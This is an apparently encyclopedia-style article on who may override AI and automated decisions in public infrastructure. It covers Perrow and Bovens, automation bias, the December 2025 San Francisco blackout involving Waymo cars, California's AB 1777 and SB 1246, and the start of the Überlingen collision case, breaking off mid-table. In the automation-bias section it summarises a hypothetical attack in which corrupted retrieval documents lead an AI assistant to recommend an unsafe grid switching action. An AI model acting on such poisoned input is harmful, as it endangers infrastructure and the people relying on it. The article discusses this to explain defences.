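# Local override of AI decisions in public infrastructure: authority, conflict with central oversight, and accountability

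## What a local override is and who shares control

A local override occurs when someone near the scene, or someone running one part of a network, stops, replaces or refuses a decision made by an automated system or a central control room. Examples include a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a pilot disconnecting the autopilot, and a firefighter stopping a driverless taxi at the edge of a fire. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence, but software now makes or shapes more of the decisions that people on the ground may want to reverse. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that support control-room staff in electricity grids, railways and air traffic, who have to trade off conflicting aims under tight time limits.

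Much of this software only advises. Human air traffic controllers and flight planners, for instance, are still ultimately responsible for safe operation. Other software has to act alone because people are too slow. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing load on a grid within milliseconds. Overrides matter most between these two extremes, where a system acts by itself but a person could still step in.

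### Five forms of override

The word "override" covers acts that differ a good deal in what they ask of the person and in what they leave behind.

| Form | What the local actor does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Stops the system | It stands still, or drops to a safe fallback state (a simpler mode that engineers tested beforehand), until someone restarts it |
| Taking manual control | Replaces the system's decisions with their own | The local actor now has to do the system's job |
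| Barring from an area | Closes a place to the system, for an hour or for good | The system keeps running everywhere else |
| Refusing an instruction | Declines to carry out one particular order | The sender has to get the result some other way |
| Opting out | Withdraws a town, a station or a piece of equipment from the scheme | Local staff or older methods run that part from then on |

Halting usually takes the least skill, but it is safe only where the system can safely stop, as a car can at the kerb but an aircraft in flight cannot. Refusing is possible only where an instruction passes through someone who can reject it. Barring and opting out tend to happen ahead of time and are more like policy than emergency action.

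Sharma and Pursiainen describe some of these forms in different terms. In their human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system runs by itself while a supervisor can interrupt it, override it or reclaim control, which corresponds to halting and manual control. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system cannot proceed without a person's approval, so that person can block a decision by doing nothing, whereas in the first arrangement the decision would go ahead.

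### The parties and their claims

Five parties may share control of an AI system in public infrastructure, such as one that times a city's traffic signals. The person on the spot might be a police officer at the junction. The central operator runs the whole network or fleet and can see all of it, as the city's traffic control room does. The deployer, such as the transport agency, uses the AI system under its own authority. The provider is the company that develops the signal-timing software, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The regulator is the public body that sets the rules for operators and can investigate, restrict or penalise them. One organisation can hold several of these roles. An agency with its own control room is both deployer and central operator, and a driverless-taxi company may be provider, deployer and central operator at once.

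The officer has a claim to decide because she can see what a vehicle detector under the road does not register, such as a driver collapsed at the wheel, and can act before a call to the control room gets through. Sharma and Pursiainen argue more generally for involving people because AI systems rely on historical data and can behave unpredictably when events are unlike anything in that data. But they reject simple human override as a sufficient answer, since stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade human judgement in these same emergencies.

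The central operator has a claim to share control because it can see effects elsewhere that the officer cannot. The deployer chose the system, was responsible for training the staff and has to keep the service running for everyone. The provider has a narrower claim, because its engineers know the conditions under which they tested the software and what it is likely to do if someone interrupts it halfway. The regulator can hold every operator to the same standard and protect people who have no contract with any of them. It is rarely present when a decision has to be made, so it influences decisions beforehand through rules or responds afterwards through investigation.

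### An invented example: three minutes of green

Suppose a building in a side street is on fire, and an officer at the junction with the main road holds the side street's light green for 3 minutes to clear the street. Meanwhile, 20 vehicles a minute arrive at the red light in the main road's single lane. If the lane was empty at the start and nobody turns off, 20 × 3 = 60 vehicles are waiting by the end. At 7 metres each, including gaps, they reach back 60 × 7 = 420 metres. The queue blocks another junction 300 metres back, so traffic unconnected to the fire, possibly including a second fire engine, cannot cross.

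The officer cannot see that other junction. The control room staff can see it on camera but cannot see the people coming out of the side street. Each would have good grounds for their decision.

The conflict begins after a little over 2 minutes, when about 43 vehicles have arrived and the queue fills the 300 metres of road back to the second junction. Until then the officer's decision only makes drivers on the main road wait. After that she is in effect also controlling the second junction, which she cannot see. A precedence rule (a rule fixed in advance that sets whose instruction prevails when two conflict) could let the officer prevail for the first two minutes and require the control room's agreement for a longer hold. Such a rule would still be crude, because the queue's growth depends on traffic. At 10 vehicles a minute the queue is only 210 metres long after 3 minutes and there is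 no conflict to settle, while at 30 a minute it reaches the second junction in under a minute and a half.

### Perrow's dilemma

The officer and the control room face a small version of a problem that the sociologist Charles Perrow treats as general in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory of his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow sorts systems by two properties.

One property is how a system's parts interact. In what Perrow calls a linear system, such as an assembly line, people can follow the effects of a failure in the middle. In a complex system, the parts share connections and feed back on one another, so two or more small failures can combine in a way no designer foresaw. The other property is coupling. A tightly coupled system has little slack, because steps come in a fixed order, processing cannot wait, and there are few substitutes. A dam is linear but tightly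 coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and the dean can take back a bad decision.

Perrow's argument about control follows from these two properties:

1. Tight coupling calls for centralised decisions. Events move fast and in a fixed sequence, and only the top of the organisation has a complete view of the system.
2. Complex interactions call for decentralised decisions. Only the operators close to the process can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures.
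3. Some systems are both complex and tightly coupled, so they need both kinds of control. Perrow thinks it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for one system to be centralised and decentralised at the same time.

Perrow counts air transport, including traffic control and airfields, among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. His central case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures coincided, any one of which the staff could have handled easily. The operators received correct but misleading indications, followed their training, and made things worse. Over half the core melted. Perrow credits the insight of someone who arrived about two hours in with saving the rest, which is evidence that a newcomer on site can help when the operators already there have got it wrong.

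Perrow found that risky systems had fairly consistently erred towards centralisation, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He granted that immediate, centralised responses to failures had advantages, and he saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, with the inefficiency it brings. Smaller redesigns can help, however. By his own account, separation rules and narrow routes somewhat loosened the coupling of air traffic control. In the signal example, the slack is the 300 metres of road, which gives the officer about two minutes to decide alone.

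A rival school, less pessimistic than Perrow, studies organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists among their features redundancy, continuous training and authority for the "individuals closest to the problems". Perrow reports that Scott Sagan applied both theories to accidents and near misses in the United States' nuclear defence system and found the high-reliability account inadequate. However, Perrow is a party to this dispute, and it is unclear how far findings about nuclear weapons apply to taxis and traffic lights.

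The same people don't need to have authority over every decision. Sharma and Pursiainen propose that infrastructure switch between kinds of oversight, or run several at once, depending on the task. This seems right for the signals, where the officer can have control for the first two minutes and the control room can take over after that. But their proposal is conceptual, and it shifts much of the difficulty to the handover, because somebody has to notice when to switch.

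### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Once the fire is out, someone will ask why the main road jammed. Three words that people often use interchangeably then need separate meanings.

Accountability is the most precisely defined of these terms, largely because of *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. The paper defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from a fine to a ruined reputation. These consequences must be possible but don't have to be imposed.

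Responsibility is a looser term that can mean having a task, or deserving blame or credit for an outcome, and theories differ on what it requires when several parties share control. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. Accountability, responsibility and liability can fall on different parties. The officer may be responsible for deciding to hold the light green and accountable to her commander for that decision, while the city is liable for any damage.

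Bovens's definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. A control room that publishes a log of every override is transparent, which helps, but nobody is accountable unless a particular body examines the log and can question the people in it. Control is broader than accountability. A control room that can cancel the officer's green light has power over her, but she is accountable to it only if she must explain herself afterwards. A rule that settles whose decision prevails during an override therefore doesn't establish who must answer for it later.

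Bovens also names two practical problems. With "many eyes", the same actor answers to several forums that apply different standards. A court would ask whether the officer's act was lawful, her professional peers would ask whether it was competent, and the city council might ask why voters were delayed for an hour. With "many hands", a forum cannot tell who contributed what. It can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, the official at the top, every member equally, or each person in proportion to their part. Bovens considers the last option by far the most morally adequate. Holding the organisation responsible is easier because the forum need not identify any individual.

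He was writing about public bodies, particularly those of the European Union. In infrastructure that uses AI, the people who contribute to a decision often work for separate organisations, some of them private, so no single chain of command connects the officer to the engineer who wrote the timing software. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners.

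### Whether people can use the power they have

A right to override is of little use if the person who holds it defers to the AI system or no longer knows how to do the work that the system does.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It causes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system failed to flag, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. People's accounts of what they would do in an emergency are therefore weak evidence that they will override a system.

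*SoK*, a survey of security risks from advanced AI in infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical attack on a power grid. An attacker corrupts the documents that an AI assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Uncertainty over what the vendor and the operator are each responsible for then hampers the response. One possible countermeasure is for the software to present several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in use in a grid control room, which sets out evidence for and against a range of options so that the operator has to choose among them.

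*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators lose the skills they need to take over from an automated system. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need time to work out what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but a person who must intervene at once has to act on minimal information.

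Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could effectively watch a display where little happens for no more than about half an hour. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster than they do and uses more variables. Her paper mainly concerns industrial process plants, and it reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. The problems she describes seem likely to affect grid dispatchers and pilots too, since they also supervise automation for long stretches.

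Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure unfolds. If it takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on simulators. Staff at one automated plant she knew of had found their own remedy, switching the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

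Unlike these operators, police officers and firefighters have no operating skill to lose, because they never ran the systems. They can learn to halt a system far more easily than to take it over. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

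## Driverless taxis in California: police, firefighters and the fleet operator

Police officers and firefighters in California now regularly have to deal with cars that are driven by machine-learning software and have no operator on the scene. The leading fleet operator is Waymo, a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo both develops the driving software and runs the fleet, so it is provider, deployer and central operator at once. At the state level, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in them. San Francisco does not issue permits for the cars on its streets.

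### The blackout of 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in a filing the following month, or about two per car.

The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases, though, a car first sends a request to remote assistance (company staff who help from a distance when a car cannot resolve a situation itself) to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. This worked in the early afternoon, but at around 5 pm the number of requests climbed far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up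 its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

Waymo's public explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It says Waymo adopted the confirmation checks during early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". The checks had worked in smaller outages, but on this account they caused much of the trouble, because they became a bottleneck when a large fleet needed them on the same evening. In Perrow's terms, the cars looked loosely coupled because each drives by itself, but they all depended on one pool of human helpers.

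The figure of 1,593 is based on the CPUC's definition of a stop, in which a car cannot proceed for 120 seconds without outside help. Waymo objects that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, and that only an expert's review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

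### When responders tried to step in

An override that depends on a telephone call is hardest to use when responders most need it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments too, gives the city's account. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers placed 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One member of staff stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The same dispatch centre took 3,978 emergency calls that day, against an average of 2,785.

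Fire department records list three emergencies that Waymo cars disrupted. The first crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, had to move a car that was blocking the way so other units could get in. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled car near 7th Street. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

The fire on Grant Avenue, in Chinatown, shows in more detail how a local instruction can fail to reach a car:

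- At 5:32 pm the city dispatched firefighters and sent driverless-car companies a message to avoid the area.
- The first crew arrived at 5:36, and the city repeated the message a minute later.
- Another fire unit then found a Waymo car fully blocking the street. A dispatcher rang Waymo at 5:43 to have it removed.
- At 5:46 Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports.
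- At 5:53 the dispatcher was still on hold.

The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that the mayor reached the operator's chief executive "pretty immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor had also needed to contact the chief executive in June 2025, after dispatchers made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response. A mayor's private contact with a chief executive can free a few cars, but it does not replace a phone line that someone answers.

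Firefighters who reach a stalled car usually try hand signals first, then talk to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If its staff cannot move the car remotely, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Manual control, the strongest form of override, is therefore the last step and depends partly on the company's cooperation.

Waymo knew of two cars that responders had moved, while the SFMTA found at least four such incidents and thinks the true number is higher, because crews in an emergency do not stop to write reports. The city concedes that it cannot neatly separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout. Its best evidence is that it identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport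 vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension did not clear the streets, because each stranded car still had to drive off or wait for someone to collect it.

### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

Waymo's remote assistants give a car information and advice but do not steer it. Only a specialist team in the United States, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight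 of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

If each of the 1,593 stops took two minutes of an assistant's time, the total would be about 53 hours of work. Shared among 70 people, that is about 46 minutes each, assuming all 70 handled only Waymo cars in San Francisco. This estimate is rough because the two minutes is an assumption and the staffing figure dates from two months after the blackout.

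Spread evenly over 11 hours, the stops would have come at about 145 an hour, enough work for five people. Even if 800 of them had fallen in a single hour, 27 people could have dealt with them. The recorded stops therefore cannot explain the backlog by themselves. The assistants may have received far more requests than the count shows, because it excludes cars that got an answer within two minutes. Alternatively, each request may have taken longer than two minutes, or most of the staff may have been busy elsewhere. Waymo's public figures do not show which explanation is correct.

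At a hearing of the city's supervisors in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the surge in remote-assistance requests had also slowed answers on the first responders' line, according to SFCTA. The channel for overriding the cars therefore slowed down at the same time as the cars failed, and for a related reason. An emergency line needs its own staff to work when the fleet is in difficulty.

Adding assistants may not be enough either. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis blocked others during the blackout. Clearing them may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if assistants handle each car separately.

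Waymo has since changed its procedures. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing, the company also described more training for emergency-line staff and a way to rank problems by urgency. Marking a region should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check from some crossings. The safety of this change depends on how often the assistants used to say no, and Waymo did not report that figure in its filing.

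### Further trouble in July 2026

The problem continued after the blackout. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) describes gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 in which robotaxis ran out of power and tow trucks had to remove them. Faster answers from remote assistants would not have freed those cars, because a car without power cannot respond to a remote operator. A police officer in the driving seat could do little more with it.

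Four days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, wrote to developers of driverless cars. It had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". The law firm Holland & Knight quotes this finding in *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (Legal 500, 2026). NHTSA cited cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. It asked developers to prioritize repairs and said it would keep using its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. The letter is useful evidence because NHTSA has no stake in San Francisco's dispute with Waymo.

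### Three local powers since 1 July 2026

California's legislature had already passed a partial remedy, Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024. The bill added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code, effective 1 July 2026. The section, published by the legal research service Counsel Stack, binds permit holders ("manufacturers" in the text) when their cars run with no human operator aboard. The officials who can use it include emergency dispatchers, police and other peace officers, and first responders.

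**Directing a remote operator.** The company must run a free telephone line for these officials whenever one of its cars is on a public road. Someone who can see the state of the whole fleet must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also carry a two-way voice device that connects an official standing beside it to a remote operator within 30 seconds. In both cases the operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

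The 30-second limit applies only to the wait for an answer, and the section sets no deadline for moving the car. It also requires the operator to have certain abilities without explicitly requiring it to do what the official asks. The phrase "as directed by an emergency response official" suggests that the official's wish should prevail, but a company could argue that it need not follow an instruction it thought dangerous. The arrangement relies on a mobile network, which a serious blackout or an earthquake may disable.

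**Using the override inside the car.** If a car has a system that lets someone on board move it, the company must give law enforcement and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. They may immobilise the car or move it as the emergency requires. This is the only one of the three powers that they can use without an answer from the company's staff, provided that getting access does not itself require a call.

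But the section does not require every car to have such a system. Waymo's cars have one, while Zoox, a rival, builds a car without a steering wheel, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1246* (2026). The duty also names only law enforcement and firefighters, so an ambulance crew that belongs to neither has no express right of access. Driverless lorries of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from this duty and the one about voice devices.

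Even a successful override takes a firefighter away from the fire. San Francisco's officials told the March hearing that their crews had become "a default roadside assistance", and Waymo's representatives accepted that responders were moving too many cars. The company says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders in the United States and elsewhere. Training makes the override quicker, but it may also encourage everyone to rely on the override.

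An official can order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area by sending the company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies the area by address, junction or coordinates. The message must include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official can extend that duration. The company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes of receiving the message. A department that wants to use these messages gives notice first, and the company then has 30 business days to supply what the department needs to begin.

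The company has two minutes to issue its direction, but the cars may take longer to get out, and a car that is stuck in traffic or waiting for an assistant cannot leave. On Grant Avenue, before the statute was in force, a Waymo car blocked a fire unit even though the city had sent two such messages. Multiple closures in one evening might also push cars into the remaining streets. The section sets no maximum area, so an official might try to close a third of a city during a blackout, though it is not yet clear whether a court would accept that as a location.

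Of the three, the geofencing message comes closest to a precedence rule, because the company must relay the instruction whether or not it agrees. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules the department adopted in April to go with the statute. Under these rules, cars already inside the zone must leave, others may not enter, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit for a breach.

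The company keeps control of nearly everything else. It writes the software, chooses the routes, sets its own staffing and decides when to suspend service. In December, city officials wanted the streets clear, but Waymo did not cancel trips at once. Its incident manager told the hearing that this was because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. The company had a fair point, since passengers on a blacked-out street at night have interests too. But it alone weighed those interests against the needs of the rest of the city, and its manager called the delay in establishing communication with the city "unacceptable".

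### Answering for a blocked street

A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so AB 1777 lets a police officer issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for breaking the state's Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance. The notice records what happened but carries no fine of its own, and it has consequences only if the DMV acts on it.

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could respond to a company's violations only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Cruise lost its permits for driverless operation. The April 2026 rules also let the department reduce a fleet's size, limit its area or hours, or require a person in the car. These smaller steps seem likely to matter more in practice, because a regulator may hesitate to suspend or revoke a permit over a dozen blocked junctions.

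Section 38751 has its own narrow sanction. The DMV must not renew or reinstate a permit, or approve an expansion of where or when the cars may operate, unless the company certifies full compliance with the requirements for the telephone line, the voice device and the in-car override. The duty to pass on geofencing messages is in a different subdivision, which the certificate does not cover, so its enforcement depends on the DMV's own rules.

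San Francisco's supervisors could do only part of what Bovens expects of a forum. At their hearing they received an apology, but company representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when capacity would increase. The supervisors could not impose a penalty, and Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, opened it by saying that "the city cannot regulate Waymo".

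Only the state agencies can penalize a company and see its detailed records of stops, so the city has little leverage beyond its officers on the street. Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it voluntarily in January 2026 without giving up the claim for its other data. The SFMTA still had no access to reports on the location and duration of each stop, which a fire department would want when planning its routes. It asked the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads.

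### Senate Bill 1246

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of its requirements start on 1 July 2028. In August, Conklin (2026) made the cities' case for the bill in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, arguing that existing law did not require companies to provide help at the scene when their vehicles crashed or blocked a road, which could leave local crews to deal with the problem.

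SB 1246 changed a great deal in the legislature, so early descriptions of it are unreliable. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticizes the first version. Lawmakers later softened that version, as the California Legislature's analysis of amendments, *SB 1246*, shows. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), is milder still.

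| Subject | Earlier versions | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least one for every three passenger cars, later one for every five | No ratio; enough staff and communications capacity to respond immediately |
| Arrival at the scene | Within 10 minutes, later within 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases | Immediate dispatch; the DMV issues guidelines on reasonable arrival times |
| Location and licence | Remote drivers and assistants in the United States, with a California licence | Remote drivers only, in the United States, with a licence valid in California |
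| Manual override | A system inside every commercial driverless car | If a car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it or switch it off |
| Blocked roads | Penalties from five minutes, even without an emergency | Penalties after 30 minutes of interference with emergency work |

The main new element is the local incident technician, who represents the company at the scene and has the authority to deal with officials and the ability to move or tow the car. The company must dispatch one immediately when it learns that a car is immobilised and in the way, or when an official or a dispatch centre asks. Traffic and parking officers will be able to make such requests, as well as police and firefighters. Had the law applied in July 2026, this requirement would have dealt with the cars without power better than any telephone line.

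Other provisions respond more directly to the blackout. If a shared fault or a loss of communications disables a substantial number of a company's cars in one area, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where the cars are and what state they are in. It must acknowledge each geofencing message within two minutes. It must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions in its own plans, so a company that did not plan for a citywide blackout could meet this requirement and still lack the capacity for one. Finally, it must respond immediately to every call, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off a car.

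#### How far the penalties reach

City attorneys and county counsel may sue under the new law, and any penalty goes to the city or county that brings the case. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each violation of the duties to dispatch technicians and notify the authorities, and up to $10,000 per vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police work for more than 30 minutes. The court must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was repeated, and may consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

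The 30-minute limit starts when an official requests a technician. In the December ambulance case, the first call came at 5:28 pm, so if staff had asked for a technician in that call, the limit would have expired at 5:58. The ambulance was still waiting for a field team at 5:55. Its 40-minute delay, the most serious the city documented, might or might not have exceeded the limit. It is also unclear whether the limit runs while a dispatcher is on hold, since the dispatcher has arguably not yet requested anything.

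The penalties are small for an operator with thousands of cars. If each of the three emergencies in December had involved one car and passed the 30-minute mark, the larger penalties would have totalled at most 3 × $10,000 = $30,000. If all 63 retrievals had involved a failure to dispatch a technician promptly, the smaller penalties would have added at most 63 × $5,000 = $315,000.

At the substation, firefighters moved the car themselves. Under the rule, if a crew does this within half an hour, the company avoids the $10,000 penalty because the city did its work for it. The company could still owe up to $5,000 if it failed to send a technician. A charge for every car that responders have to move would have addressed this problem better, but it would also have given companies a reason to dispute whether the crew needed to move the car.

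### The industry's objections

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed the bill and asked the legislature to let the new DMV rules and section 38751 take effect first. It argued that further mandates would disrupt these, that no other state had anything equivalent, and that companies already worked closely with police and fire departments. Waiting made sense, since nobody had yet seen the 30-second rule in operation. The July 2028 start date partly meets the request, because it leaves two years to see whether the existing rules are enough.

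The dispute over staffing ratios centered on what remote staff do. The Reason Foundation objected that a fixed ratio ignored the difference between driving a car remotely and advising it, and had no connection to how often cars need help. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that a person watching automated vehicles does best with between five and seven. With only three, supervisors tended to mistake normal driving for a fault. But Waymo's assistants answer requests and do not watch cars continuously, so the finding is weak support for any ratio, including the one-to-five ratio then in the bill. Waymo's figures imply about 43 cars per assistant, though not all of those cars are on the road at once. A rule about how quickly staff respond, tested under the load of a large outage, would address the problem better than a staffing ratio.

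The committee also thought a fixed maximum arrival time unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable. Lawmakers conceded the point, and the DMV's guidelines must now take account of location, the type of incident and road conditions. A second committee, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, warned in *SB 1246* (2026) that requiring notice whenever several cars had a fault could flood emergency staff with trivial messages. The enacted text therefore requires notice only when a substantial number of cars are affected. The committee also called it seemingly arbitrary to require outside contractors to employ at least 50 technicians, since a small towing firm might be closer. The final law lets a contractor qualify instead by using tow operators that already work with public agencies.

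Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The Service Employees International Union, which sponsored the bill, has also been helping taxi and delivery drivers to organise, and it told the March hearing that driverless cars threaten their livelihoods. Its interest in jobs may help explain why early versions of the bill were so specific about who may do the remote work and where, but the city's records support its account of the blackout.

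### Federal, state and city powers

Federal law governs how vehicles are built, and states govern licensing and traffic. A driverless car blurs this division because its software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. The federal Motor Vehicle Safety Act generally prevents, or "pre-empts", state vehicle safety standards that are inconsistent with federal ones. The transportation committee thought parts of SB 1246 might be pre-empted, particularly a plan for the California Highway Patrol to approve the design of manual override systems.

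Lawmakers dropped that plan, and most of the remaining provisions concern staffing, communication and conduct on the road, which are easier to defend as traffic regulation. Some risk remains because the DMV must refuse to permit any commercial car without manual controls unless remote staff can put it in neutral, move it or switch it off. A manufacturer could argue that this is a design standard. The committee also worried that requiring a California licence, which in effect means living in the state, might be unconstitutional. The final wording avoids this problem by accepting any licence valid in California.

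Federal policy may still change the situation in California. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles that announces future rules but creates no binding duties. A bill in Congress, H.R. 10033, would require a 24-hour emergency line and have NHTSA set minimum standards for how driverless cars support responders. The law firm Holland & Knight expects no action on it in this Congress. If NHTSA adopted such standards, companies would have stronger grounds to challenge any California requirement that differed from them.

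Cities have the least say, and cannot set conditions before driverless taxis arrive. SB 915, a bill that would have required local authorisation before a service could operate, stalled in committee in 2024. A city's officers can direct and move cars, close areas to them and issue notices. Its attorneys could already prosecute violations of the law on passenger carriers, and from 2028 they can also sue under SB 1246. Airports, by contrast, grant driverless taxis access by permit and contract, so Waymo has to negotiate with each of them. Similarly, the SFMTA has noticed that in San Francisco companies cooperate best with local agencies while a state permit decision is pending.

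### If an officer moves the car and damages it

Neither section 38751 nor SB 1246 covers who pays if a police officer or firefighter damages a driverless car, or hits somebody with it, while moving it. The DMV's summary of its April rules mentions no such provision either. Under SB 1246, the company may have to pay the city a penalty for obstruction, but this is not compensation for damage.

A dispute would presumably fall under the state's general law on negligence and on claims against public bodies, and liability could depend on who was in control of the car. A firefighter may drive it away with the company's consent, or without having reached anyone there. A remote operator employed by the company may move it on an officer's orders. The officer has a direct view of the street, while the operator relies on the car's cameras but knows a model the officer may never have driven.

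Regardless of who a court ordered to pay damages, people might blame the officer as the person nearest to the accident, a pattern some scholars call a moral crumple zone. A firefighter who is unsure whether they would be blamed has a reason to wait for the company to send someone, which brings back the delay the legislature wanted to end.

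## The Überlingen collision: when a cockpit system and a controller disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, a town in southern Germany. All 71 people on both aircraft died. In the last minute before the collision, the Tupolev's pilots followed a Swiss air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although the collision-avoidance system in their cockpit advised them to climb.

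This reverses the situation in San Francisco. The local decision came from a machine and the central one from a human, so the pilots would have had to overrule a person to do what the machine advised. The case shows what happens when two instructions conflict, but it is a poor guide to how learned software goes wrong, because the machine applied rules that engineers had written and used no machine learning.

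### What the cockpit system does

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. (ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system, is the international term for such equipment.)

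TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and every second it recalculates the time until each one's closest approach. At cruising height, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before closest approach to alert the pilots to the other aircraft, and a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", about 35 seconds before. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves, and the system is designed for them to start within five seconds.

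### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles.

| Seconds left | Cockpit systems | Controller | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Alert both crews to traffic | | The Tupolev's crew is already watching the Boeing |
| 43 | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Advise the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | Finishes his message | Both aircraft begin to descend |
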